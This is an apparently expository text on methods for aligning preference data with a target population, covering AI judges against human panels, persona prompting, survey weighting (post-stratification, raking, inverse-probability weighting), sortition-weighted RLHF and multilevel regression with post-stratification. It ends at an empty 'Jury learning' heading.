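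A judge can predict a group's average better than most individuals do and still be a poor replacement for a panel. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, asked 36 people to rate how well ten kinds of advertisement would fit at 31 places in chatbot answers. GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.66 with the people's average. The researchers also measured how closely each person's ratings followed the average of the other 35, and GPT-5 did better than 29 of the 36 people.

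*Rater equivalence* is the number of randomly chosen people whose average rating predicts the group's average as well as an AI judge does. For GPT-5, it was only about two. Each person's rating combines a shared view and personal quirks, and averaging even two people's ratings cancels some of the quirks.

The reliability formula applied to SummEval's panels shows how quickly this happens, because a panel's average correlates with the average of a very large group at the square root of the panel's reliability. A correlation of 0.66 for two people implies that two individuals' ratings correlate at about 0.28, which gives these approximate values:

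| People averaged | Correlation with the group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.89 |

Five people per item would therefore predict the group considerably better than GPT-5. The study's participants were all recruited in China and had at least some college education, so the number of people needed to match GPT-5 might differ in another population.

Xu and colleagues found that averaging several AI judges added little, and they suspect that models' errors are less independent than people's. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Six models rated how strongly people from different cultures would express various emotions. The models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with each other, on average, but at only 0.47 with people's ratings. If those figures held for every pair, averaging all six models would raise the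 correlation with people to 0.54, and averaging a thousand would raise it only to 0.55.

### Predicting the average and reproducing disagreement

Most ways of scoring a judge reward it for giving the majority's answer. If a share p_i of people give answer i, and the judge gives that answer with probability q_i, its chance of matching a random person is Σ p_i q_i. That chance can never exceed the largest p_i, so the judge does best by always giving the most common answer. Calderon and colleagues prove the equivalent result for their test, in which a judge that always gives the majority verdict, or the mean on a numerical scale, gets a perfect advantage score. Such a judge could pass the test while providing no information about how divided people are.

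Li, Li and Qiu (2025) suggest in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* that this incentive explains why simulated survey answers vary too little. The explanation is plausible for models whose training rewards a single best response. It fits less well with the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, because the usual scoring rule there rewards the model for giving each continuation its true probability. Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version of their test for developers who need to preserve disagreement. A judge fails it if adding its ratings makes the panel much less or much more consistent.

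*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) shows how far an AI judge can differ from a group of readers who disagree among themselves. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair had one story by a *reasoning model*, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, and one by a model without that training. The AI judge combined ratings from three open models.

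| Reasoning model and its rival | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (standard) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (more reasoning) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The two columns exaggerate the difference, because the judge gave one verdict per pair and the readers gave seven. If 55% of readers had preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that perfectly predicted the majority would have chosen that model 100% of the time. But this can't explain the DeepSeek result, where the readers tended to prefer the other model's stories and the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs.

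The readers' average alpha was 0.07, far below the level at which a replacement test is useful. Individual readers chose the reasoning model between 37% and 80% of the time. They don't seem to have answered at random, because for six of the seven, the overall preference closely followed at least one specific quality, such as how engaging the story was. With so few readers, none of the overall human preferences in the table is statistically distinguishable from an even split.

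The judge had done reasonably well beforehand on stories from an earlier study, where its ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with readers' averages. Those stories ranged from human writing to the output of weak models from 2023, so the differences in quality were large. The new pairs were much closer in quality, and the judge may have relied on features that readers cared about less. For instance, it gave higher ratings to stories with shorter sentences, though this can't explain its preference for R1, whose sentences were about as long as V3's. A developer who has validated a judge on one generation of models therefore needs to test it again on the next.

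### Training a judge to predict shares

An AI judge can estimate the percentage of people who would prefer each answer instead of just picking a winner. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models to do this. They tried two methods, each using 50,000 votes. The first used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each and trained the model to write out the share of voters who preferred answer B. The second used another 50,000 prompts with one vote each and applied reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how close the model's estimate was to the vote.

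It may seem odd that a model could learn a percentage from single votes. The method works because of the *Brier* reward, 1 − (p − y)², where p is the model's estimate and y is 1 if the voter chose B and 0 otherwise. If the true share is s, the average reward is

1 − s(1 − p)² − (1 − s)p²

which is highest when p equals s. In the health example, 56% of users prefer B. A model that answers "100%" earns 0.56 on average, while a model that answers "56%" earns 0.75. Rewarding the model only for picking the right winner would give it no reason to distinguish a split of 56% to 44% from a unanimous vote.

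Training with the Brier reward on single votes worked best. It reduced Gemma 2 9B's typical error in the predicted share from about 35 percentage points to 28 (the square roots of the mean squared errors, 0.1255 and 0.0764). The model also picked the majority's choice 87% of the time, up from 78%. Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget is better spent on many prompts with one vote each than on fewer prompts with ten. But the training method changed along with the data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from having more prompts.

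An error of 28 points is still large. Ten votes are a noisy measure of a share, but that noise would typically make a perfect judge miss by no more than 16 points. A much simpler correction, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number, reduced the error to 29 points for Gemma. It did less well for the other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where the error was 34 points, compared with 30 after Brier training.

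More importantly, the votes all came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, rather than from people. The experiment shows that a judge can learn to predict how a population of votes is divided, but not that the votes resemble those of any human group. The method would apply directly to real votes, and a developer with a large set of single verdicts from users could try it.

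### Information that the judge's score leaves out

A judge's internal state can contain more information about quality than its score reports. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* examined these in two open models while they rated the SummEval news summaries. The researchers picked out a few dozen features of the activations that differed between good and bad summaries. From these, they built a *probe*, a simple statistical model that predicts the experts' ratings, and tested it on 320 other summaries. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha with the experts:

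| Quality | Gemma 3 score | Gemma 3 probe | Qwen 3.5 score | Qwen 3.5 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probe did better in seven of eight cases, though the gains for relevance were so small that they could be chance. The reversal for fluency may be partly due to a poor prompt, which instructed the models to look for formatting problems even though every summary in the dataset is in lower case.

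The comparison favours the probe because it learned from 1,280 summaries with expert ratings, while the judge was given none. Using the same ratings to adjust the judge's reported score improved it, but the probe still did better. It is unclear whether the models use the information the probe detects when they produce a score.

A probe learns the standards of whoever supplied its ratings, so a developer could train one on users' ratings instead of experts'. The paper includes no test of this, and training such a probe would require access to the judge's activations, which most leading commercial models don't provide.

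### Persona prompting

*Persona prompting* means telling a model to answer as a person with stated characteristics, such as a 70-year-old woman without a degree. A developer could create hundreds of personas in the same proportions as the target population and treat their answers as survey responses. If the personas answered as the real groups do, this would be a cheap way to fill empty cells.

How well an AI model stands in for a population depends on the type of model and the form of the question. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared three *base models*, which are trained only to predict text, with versions trained further as assistants. On an economic survey by the Pew Research Center, the base models were better at answering as individual respondents, while the assistant versions were generally better at directly estimating how answers were distributed.

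Developers often validate a persona panel by checking that its totals match a published survey. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, shows why this isn't enough. Doudkin gave panels of up to 500 personas, each with four demographic traits, questions on which people could tick several options. The main analysis covered three sets of questions and compared the following methods by their average error across nine pairings of a model with a set of questions:

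| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Each persona ticks options | 12.4 points |
| Each persona gives the probability of ticking each option | 5.3 points |
| The model estimates population percentages, with no personas | 6.3 points |

When personas ticked options, 66 of the 128 combinations of model and option received no ticks. With two of the five models, no persona reported an emergency room visit, compared with 22% of real respondents. Asking directly for population percentages, without personas, was more accurate than having personas tick options in all nine pairings. The probability method was slightly more accurate on average than the direct question, but beat it in only four of the nine pairings. Since the direct question can match the totals that well without simulating anyone, accurate totals can't be evidence that a panel simulates people.

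A panel can also match a population's totals but be wrong about its subgroups. If 44% of older personas and 44% of younger ones preferred answer A, the panel would match the overall figure for the health assistant's users exactly but be wrong by 14 points for older people and 21 for younger people. Doudkin tested three demographic subgroups whose figures nobody had published. Repeating the national figures for each subgroup gave an average error of 7.0 points, compared with 7.5 for the direct question and 7.7 for the better of the two persona methods.

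In 30 further subgroups, the personas' probabilities predicted fairly well which groups would tick an option more often, but the overall levels were off by about 4.5 points. The personas contained some information about demographic differences, and a few real answers could help to correct their estimates. Adding more personas wouldn't have helped much, because the panels of 500 contained only 57 to 120 different descriptions. Doudkin has a commercial interest in simulated panels, which makes these negative results more credible. The surveys asked about behaviour and political issues, so the errors may differ in size for judgments of chatbot answers.

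Simulated people are also too uniform. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared their six models with 598 people who had rated emotions on a scale from 1 to 6. They measured variety by the *effective number of categories*,

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

where p_i is the share of ratings at point i. It equals 6 if people use every point equally often and 1 if they all choose the same one.

| Group | People | Models, on average |
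|---|---|---|
| United States (European Americans) | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Mexico | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Chile | 5.3 | 3.2 |

Some of the uniformity may come from the prompts, which gave a cultural identity but nothing else that makes people differ. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, didn't significantly increase the variety of answers in most of the models. Variety increased most in Qwen 3, whose answers then moved further from the human patterns.

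In this study, the gap in variety was largest for the American persona, even though so much of the models' training text is American. European Americans reported expressing emotions that assert independence, such as pride, more strongly than emotions that bind people together, such as friendly feelings. All six models reversed this order. They got the order right for Latin Americans only because they gave the same order for everyone. Prompting the Mexican and Chilean personas in English instead of Spanish brought most models closer to the human patterns.

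The mixed results on SummEval and MultiPref don't show that AI judges reliably match experts better than crowdworkers, or the reverse. A judge whose verdicts barely change with the persona it is given will look accurate for any group that happens to agree with those verdicts, so a good match with one group is no reason to trust the judge for another.

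## Reweighting raters to match the target population

Human raters, unlike AI judges, have ages and experiences that a developer can record and compare with the target population's. If the pool has the wrong mix, the developer can give each rater a *weight*, so that some verdicts count for more than others. The estimate is then a weighted average,

estimate = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i

where w_i is rater i's weight and y_i is 1 if that rater prefers answer A and 0 otherwise. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

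### Post-stratification

Suppose the health assistant's developer can afford only 200 raters, with the same mix as before. Forty are 55 or over, and 40% of them prefer A. The other 160 are younger, and 65% of them prefer A. *Post-stratification* gives everyone in a group the same weight, which is the group's share of the target divided by its share of the pool:

- 55 or over: 0.6 / 0.2 = 3
- Under 55: 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5

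The older raters now count as 120 people and the younger ones as 80, matching the target's 60:40 split. The estimate falls from 60% to (120 × 40 + 80 × 65) / 200 = 50%. This removes the 10-point composition error but leaves the 6-point within-group difference, because reweighting doesn't correct for differences between raters and users in the same age group.

Post-stratification needs the target's share of every combination of traits, or cell, and at least one rater in each. This quickly becomes impossible as traits are added. Two sexes, six age groups and 17 regions make 204 cells, more than the developer has raters. When *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021) divided a survey's population by all eight of its chosen traits, the cells with any respondents covered less than a quarter of that population.

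*Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) stresses that weights depend on the whole survey. They are easy to mistake for fixed facts about each rater because they are usually stored as a column in the data. If 20 more older people joined the health pool, the weights would drop from 3 to 2.2 for older raters and rise from 0.5 to 0.55 for younger ones. A developer who adds raters, or removes some with a quality filter, has to recalculate the weights.

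### Raking

Developers often know how many users are over 55 and how many have a degree, but not how many are both. *Raking* needs only these separate totals. It adjusts the raters' weights to match the users on one trait at a time, and repeats until all the traits match.

Suppose half of the 40 older raters have a degree, as do 120 of the 160 younger ones, while only 40% of the target does. Raking starts with the age weights of 3 and 0.5. It then multiplies the weight of everyone with a degree by one factor, and of everyone without a degree by another, so that education matches too. This upsets the age balance, so it goes back to age:

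| Step | Share aged 55 or over | Share with a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 20% | 70% |
| Adjust age | 60% | 60% |
| Adjust education | 65% | 40% |
| Adjust age again | 60% | 41.3% |
| Adjust education again | 60.3% | 40% |
| After further rounds | 60% | 40% |

The final weights are about 4.2 for older raters without a degree, 1.8 for older raters with a degree, 0.9 for younger raters without a degree and 0.4 for younger raters with a degree.

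Raking gives older people without a degree 42% of the total weight. That figure depends partly on the pool, because raking preserves the pool's relationship between age and education (the odds of having a degree are a third as high for older raters as for younger ones). The two totals alone would allow any share from 20% to 60%. If the relationship is different in the user population, the weights for the combinations will be wrong even though both totals are right. In *balance*, a guide to Meta's open-source weighting software, Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) therefore advise against using raked weights to estimate one subgroup's opinion when joint figures are available. They also warn that the result can depend on the order in which raking adjusts for the traits.

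The remaining error in the combinations may be small. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared a million AI-generated personas with South Korea's population register by sex, age and region. Raking cut the largest error in any subgroup's share from 1.81 percentage points to 0.73. But the personas' designers had built them to resemble the population, which nobody does for a pool of contractors. The choice of population figures also made a difference. Over the 15 months to April 2026, the largest change in any subgroup's share of the register was 1.6 points, and a census that included foreign residents gave different shares.

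### Inverse-probability weighting

In a random survey, the researcher knows each person's chance of selection and can weight each response by one divided by that chance. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) describes the usual next steps as adjusting for people who didn't respond and then raking to population totals.

Even when the chance of selection is known, weights based on it alone can be wrong if some people are more likely to respond than others. Two US election polls from 1988, discussed in *Rejoinder* (2007), picked households at random and then one adult in each. Someone who lived with three other adults had a quarter of the chance of being picked that someone who lived alone had, so in theory should have had four times the weight. But larger households were more likely to respond, so weights proportional to household size would have overcorrected.

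Nobody knows the chance that a given person ends up as a rater on a crowdwork site, so a developer has to estimate it. One way is to put the raters in a single file with a random sample of the target and fit a model that predicts, from a person's traits, the probability p that this person is one of the raters. The weight is then

w = (1 − p) / p

Suppose the developer combines the 200 raters with a random sample of 200 users, 120 of them older and 80 younger. Of the 160 older people in the file, 40 are raters, so p is 0.25 and the weight is 3. Of the 240 younger people, 160 are raters, so p is 0.67 and the weight is 0.5. With one trait split into two groups, the method is just post-stratification by another route. Its advantage comes with many traits, or with traits such as exact age that don't divide naturally into groups. A logistic regression can then estimate p from all of them together:

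ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × confidence with computers + …

The model needs records of individual people in the population, not just totals, with every trait measured as it was for the raters. When Mercer and colleagues tested weighting methods for the Pew Research Center, no single dataset had all the traits they used, so they took a large census survey and used a statistical model to fill in the missing answers about politics and religion.

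The method fails if the model is wrong, for example if raters are mostly middle-aged but the model assumes that participation falls steadily with age. It also produces huge weights where raters and the target population overlap little, so someone with a 1% chance of being a rater gets a weight of 99. Sarig and colleagues limit this with a technique that reduces the influence of traits that don't predict who takes part, or drops them. The technique keeps traits that predict participation but not the answers. These add noise for no benefit, so the developer has to remove them by hand.

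In the Pew study, more complex methods did little or no better than raking. With the fuller set of traits, raking left an average error of 6.3 points whether the sample had 2,000 people or 8,000. Inverse-probability weighting left 6.7 points with the smaller sample and 6.4 with the larger. *Matching*, which picks the most similar respondent for each member of a representative sample and discards the rest, did worse than raking at 2,000 (7.3 points) and slightly better at 8,000 (6.0). Raking is therefore a sensible default for a developer who has the population totals it requires.

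### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because it leans on fewer people. The standard measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted raters that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

For the health pool, the weights add up to 200 and their squares add up to 40 × 9 + 160 × 0.25 = 400, so n_eff is 200² / 400 = 100, and half the raters' worth of information is lost. If the developer had recruited 120 older and 80 younger people in the first place, every weight would be 1 and n_eff would be 200.

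The loss grows when the developer also weights by raters' confidence with computers, the trait that explains the within-group difference. The pool has 30 older raters who are confident and only 10 who aren't. Those 10 have to represent 45% of the target population, so each gets a weight of 9.

| Weighting | Estimate | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 200 | 3.5 points |
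| By age | 50% | 100 | 4.9 points |
| By age and confidence | 44% | 45 | 6.5 points |

The last row is right on average, but each of those 10 people has 4.5% of the total weight, so the estimate would move by 4.5 points if one of them had a different opinion.

The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the verdicts. When they are related, as here, it is only a rough guide and can overstate the standard error. In the last row, an effective sample of 45 implies a standard error of about 7.4 points, but the true one is 6.5 because people within a group agree with each other more than people in general do.

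Effective sample size also measures only noise, not bias. In the Pew study, going from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews reduced the average post-raking margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, while the average error stayed at 6.3.

### Trimming weights and merging cells

Survey researchers usually treat very large weights as a warning sign. According to Song and Hong, South Korea's rules for election polls only allow weighting ratios for sex, age and region between 0.7 and 1.5, a range that excludes both of the health pool's weights, 3 and 0.5.

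One remedy is *trimming*, which means capping the largest weights. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) used a cap of 10, and chose it to be moderate because trimming brings back some of the bias that the weights had removed. In the version that *Prevalence and trend estimation from observational data with highly variable post-stratification weights* (2016) describes, the other weights rise to make up the lost total. Applied to the weights for age and confidence, it gives these results:

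| Cap | Estimate | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 6.5 points | 6.5 points |
| 8 | 45.7% | 5.9 points | 6.2 points |
| 6 | 49.2% | 4.9 points | 7.1 points |
| 4 | 52.6% | 4.0 points | 9.5 points |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and squared noise. Trimming the weights lightly reduces it slightly, but trimming them heavily increases it. A real developer sees only the middle two columns, where the heaviest trim looks best. It is safer to set the cap before looking at the verdicts and to report the estimate with and without it.

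The other remedy is to merge small cells with similar ones. Merging the two groups of older raters restores the plain age weights, which give an estimate of 50% and an effective sample size of 100. Trimming is an implicit form of merging because it gives part of one group's share to the others, but explicit merging requires the developer to state which groups are assumed to judge alike.

The web survey study put one invented respondent in each empty cell so that the software could run, then deleted these invented respondents. The sample still had no real respondents in those cells.

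After weighting, the developer should compare the pool with the target again, including on traits that the weights ignored. Sarig and colleagues recommend dividing the gap between the two averages by the target's standard deviation. Weighting by age reduces this measure from 0.82 to 0 for age, but only from 0.80 to 0.60 for the share of people who are older and not confident with computers, so the weighted pool still has far too few of them. A developer who had recorded confidence with computers but not weighted by it would find the problem in this comparison.

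### Putting the weights into training

A developer may want to train a model on the weighted verdicts and not just estimate a percentage. The first step is to equalise the raters' total influence, because some people judge many more pairs than others. If each younger health rater judged 100 pairs and each older one 50, weights of 3 and 0.5 on the individual verdicts would give older people 6,000 units of influence out of 14,000, or 43% instead of the intended 60%. Dividing each verdict's weight by the number that its rater gave solves this. The training objective becomes

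loss = Σ w_i L_i / Σ w_i

where L_i is the average loss on rater i's verdicts. The loss on one verdict is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. For a single pair of answers, the probability that minimises the weighted loss is the weighted share of raters who prefer A, so a reward model fitted to the age-weighted health verdicts would score A and B equally.

If the training software doesn't accept weights, the developer can copy verdicts instead. Doubling the health weights gives whole numbers, 6 and 1, so each older rater's verdict appears six times and each younger rater's once. The dataset grows to 400 verdicts but still comes from 200 people. Treating the copies as new data would give a standard error of 2.5 points, about half the real one.

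A third option is to train only on a panel that already has the right mix. The largest such panel in the health pool has all 40 older raters and 27 younger ones, which leaves out 133 raters. Weighting everyone gives an effective sample size of 100, compared with 67 for the panel, so the panel should normally do worse.

### PAIR: copying the labels

Eckman and colleagues' simulation with offensive tweets, which showed how an unbalanced pool harms a classifier, was also a test of their remedy. PAIR, short for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, copies the labels of underrepresented annotators. If P_s is a group's share of the population and S_s its share of the pool, the number of extra copies of each label is

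n = round(K × P_s / S_s) − 1

The constant K scales the weights so that they round sensibly.

The researchers started with 12 real labels for each tweet. If a share p of these called the tweet offensive, type A annotators did so with probability p − β and type B annotators with probability p + β, within the limits of 0 and 1. They varied β from 0.05 to 0.30. The population was half A and half B, and the researchers built four training sets:

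| Training set | Labels from A | Labels from B |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

In the smaller unbalanced set, the weights are 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 for B. Multiplying them by K = 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so each of B's labels gets one extra copy and A's get none.

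Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, five times on each set. They measured the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of annotators who found it offensive. For offensive language, the corrected model's gap stayed close to the representative model's at every β, so PAIR prevented the drift that the unbalanced models showed. The F1 score, a measure of yes-or-no accuracy, was about the same for all four models.

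For hate speech, which made up 16.7% of the labels, the correction did not clearly help. The unbalanced models seemed better calibrated than the representative one over part of the range. The scoring may be partly responsible. If nobody in the original data called a tweet hateful and β is 0.2, A annotators flag it 0% of the time and B annotators 20%, so the simulated population's true share is 10%. The scoring formula compares predictions with the original 0%, which penalises a model for learning the population's view and favours one trained mostly on A. This distortion disappears on tweets where p was between 0.4 and 0.6, and the representative and corrected models showed signs of doing better on those tweets for hate speech too.

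PAIR works in this simulation under ideal conditions. Every difference between annotators came from their type, the developer knew each one's type, and B annotators in the pool judged exactly as B people in the population did. The experiment shows that copying labels can correct the error that a wrong mix of annotators causes in a trained model, but not how much of the error in a real pool comes from the mix. The researchers also generated only one version of each dataset, so the results partly reflect chance.

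### Sortition: choosing a panel by lottery

Citizens' assemblies are often chosen by *sortition*, a lottery among volunteers with quotas for traits such as age and region. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies sortition to the PRISM dataset, with 57,750 preference pairs from 1,394 raters. The lottery draws a panel of 145 raters that fits US quotas on seven traits. It gives the rater least likely to be selected as high a chance as possible, so that nobody with a rare combination of traits is excluded.

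The researchers used the lottery in two ways. The *hard panel* scheme draws one panel and trains only on its members' verdicts. The *soft panel* scheme trains on everyone but weights each rater by their chance of being drawn, π_i. In the health pool, a lottery for 30 older and 20 younger seats would give each older rater a 0.75 chance and each younger rater a 0.125 chance, a ratio of six to one, which is the same as the ratio of 3 to 0.5.

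In expectation over the panel lottery, the hard objective equals the soft one. For a panel of k raters, the hard objective is the average of L_i over its members. Rater i is on the panel with probability π_i, so the expected value is Σ π_i L_i / k. The probabilities π_i sum to k, so this is the average of L_i weighted by π_i, which is the soft objective.

To test the schemes, the researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that had so far only been trained to predict text. They used data weighted by each scheme, the unweighted data, and PRISM's own census-matched US subset. The evaluation used a 75-clause constitution for AI, based on rules that about 1,000 US adults had earlier proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

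The hard panel's model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time, and the soft panel's model beat it 52.0% of the time. The table also shows how many of its four rivals each model beat on average, and how many passes it made through the training data. The number of passes follows from the researchers' decision to train every model for the same number of steps.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Passes through the data | Rivals beaten |
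|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The researchers concluded that a representative mix of raters produces a model closer to the public's values. The bottom two PRISM-wide models support this, because they differ only in how the raters are weighted, but the gain is just 0.08. Moving from the soft to the hard panel gained 0.45, even though the expected mix of raters stayed the same. Something other than representativeness probably explains most of the hard panel's success.

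Chance is one possible explanation, since the equality holds for the average panel and the researchers trained on only one. Their confidence interval for the 61.8% (60.2% to 63.4%) reflects variation between questions but not between panels. Repeated training could also explain the result. The models' order in the table follows the number of passes through the data, and repeated passes over a small set may have taught a raw text predictor more about what a good chat answer looks like, regardless of who the raters were.

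The researchers checked whether the hard panel's model had simply changed more in training. Its parameters had moved about 15% further from their starting values than the unweighted model's. They retrained it for 2,200 steps instead of 3,538, which made the distances nearly equal. The ranking stayed the same, and the gaps shrank slightly. This is good evidence that the size of the change doesn't explain the ranking. Repetition still could, because the shorter run went through each pair about 12 times. Training on several random panels of 145, without quotas, would separate the effect of the quotas from the effect of a small dataset.

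It's also doubtful whether the panel represented Americans. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. The researchers accepted this in order to fill the quotas, but it assumes that a 60-year-old British woman judges as an American one does. In addition, the judge was an AI model, GPT-5.2. Its five rankings of the answers to each question agreed well with each other, which shows that the model is consistent but not that the US public would have ranked the answers the same way.

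The version of the paper for ICML, a machine learning conference, adds a second preference dataset and tests other weighting functions and panel sizes. It concludes more cautiously that the correction is "useful but dataset-dependent". The hard panel still gives the best result on PRISM, but the soft panel is more competitive where selecting a panel discards much better data. For a developer with few raters from the groups that matter, weighting everyone is the safer starting point.

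### Raters recruited through networks

Some projects recruit raters through other raters, communities or institutions, which makes well-connected people more likely to be invited. In the simplest case, someone with 20 contacts is four times as likely to be invited as someone with 5, and should therefore get a quarter of the weight. Raters' age and education won't reveal this difference, because two people who match on both can have very different numbers of contacts.

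*Graph-Preference Learning* (2026) trains a preference model for a chosen target population by using the relationships among raters to adjust how much each person's feedback counts. In experiments with simulated networks and with preference data for language models, this method recovered the target population's preferences more accurately than standard training and reduced differences in performance between language groups. However, the complete network is known in a simulation, whereas a developer may know only who referred whom.

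Networks also reduce precision because friends tend to think alike, and the formula for effective sample size doesn't account for this. If the 200 health raters came in 20 chains of 10 friends, and verdicts within a chain had a correlation of only 0.1, the estimate would be as noisy as one from 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 105, independent raters. The age weights would roughly halve that again, to about 53.

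## Modelling group judgments and projecting them onto the population

Weighting relies on each group's raters to represent that group, however few they are. In the health pool of 200, only ten older raters aren't confident with computers, and they have to represent 45% of the users. If the developer also divides the country into five regions, about two of these raters remain in each, and with two raters, a group's raw figure can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. *Multilevel regression and post-stratification* (MRP) replaces these raw figures with predictions from a statistical model, which uses every group's verdicts to improve each group's estimate. The developer then averages the predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population.

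### Partial pooling

A developer could estimate a small group's preference from its own raters alone, or ignore the group and use the overall average. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that gives a group's own verdicts more weight the more raters it has. The lecture slides *Random Effects ANOVA* give an approximate formula:

estimate = (n/σ² × group average + 1/τ² × overall average) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

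Here n is the number of raters in the group, σ² is the variance of individual verdicts within a group, and τ² is the variance of the true averages between groups.

Among the ten older raters who aren't confident with computers, about 25% prefer answer A, compared with 60% of the whole pool. With 60% support, σ² is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose that groups typically differ from the overall average by 15 points, so τ² is 0.15², or 0.0225. Then n/σ² is 41.7, 1/τ² is 44.4, and the estimate is (41.7 × 25 + 44.4 × 60) / 86.1 = 43%. With other numbers of raters, the same 25% would give:

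| Raters in the group | Weight on the group's own verdicts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 16% | 54% |
| 10 | 48% | 43% |
| 50 | 82% | 31% |
| 200 | 95% | 27% |

In practice, the software estimates τ from the data and pools more heavily if the groups turn out to judge alike.

The true figure for this group is 25%, so pooling has made the estimate worse. The developer can't tell, because chance alone would typically move the average of ten such raters by about 14 points. Pooling reduces the typical error over many groups, but it makes unusual groups look more ordinary than they are. This does more harm here because the unusual group is nearly half of the target. Applying the formula to all three groups in the pool gives 49% for confident older people, 43% for other older people and 65% for younger people. This raises the population estimate from 44% to 53%. The standard error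 falls from 6.5 points to about 4, but the estimate is now 9 points too high.

### A prediction for every cell

The remedy is to pull each group towards a better guess than the overall average. MRP gets that guess from a regression on the raters' traits:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + a_age + a_confidence + a_region

where p is the probability that a rater in a given cell prefers A, α sets the overall level, and each a is an adjustment for one trait. The model assumes that the adjustments for a trait such as region come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and it estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. A trait that makes little difference therefore gets small adjustments.

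Suppose the regression predicts that 25% of older people who aren't confident with computers prefer A, and that regions differ by only about 5 points. Two of the raters in the north belong to this group, and neither prefers A. Their raw figure is 0%, but the pooled estimate is 24%, because two verdicts are weak evidence that the north is unusual. For a region with no such raters, the estimate is the regression's 25%.

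Once the model has a prediction for every cell, the developer multiplies each prediction by the cell's share of the target population and adds the results. Averaging over only some cells gives an estimate for a subgroup, such as older people in the north. Like ordinary post-stratification, this step usually needs the population share of every combination of traits. MRP also takes more work than raking when a survey has many questions. In *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls*, the Pew Research Center notes that MRP requires a new model for each question, while a single set of raking weights can serve a whole survey.

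### The Xbox polls

Pollsters use MRP to estimate opinion in individual US states from national surveys. Its best-known test on an unrepresentative pool is reported in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015). In the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, 345,858 users of the Xbox gaming platform reported how they would vote. Men made up 93% of these users but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the users but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers suggested that Mitt Romney would win by a landslide, but he lost the election.

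Wang and colleagues divided the electorate by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. This produced 176,256 cells, averaging about two respondents each. One regression predicted whether a person supported either major candidate, and another predicted which one. They took each cell's share of the population from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008, because the usual census survey doesn't record party.

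On the day before the election, the estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was within 0.6 points of the result. The median error across the states and Washington, DC was 1.8 points. Even for women aged 65 or over, who must have been rare on Xbox, the estimate was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. Estimates for some other groups were further off, including white moderates, for whom the difference was 7 points.

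One accurate national figure could be luck, so the results for states and subgroups are better evidence. But elections are an unusually easy case, because party and past vote predict a person's next vote very well. Developers have no predictor as strong for which chatbot answer someone will prefer. Health surveys may be a closer parallel. The blog post *Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) vs. survey sample weighting* reports a health survey case study in which MRP was generally more accurate and precise than conventional weights.

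### Jury learning

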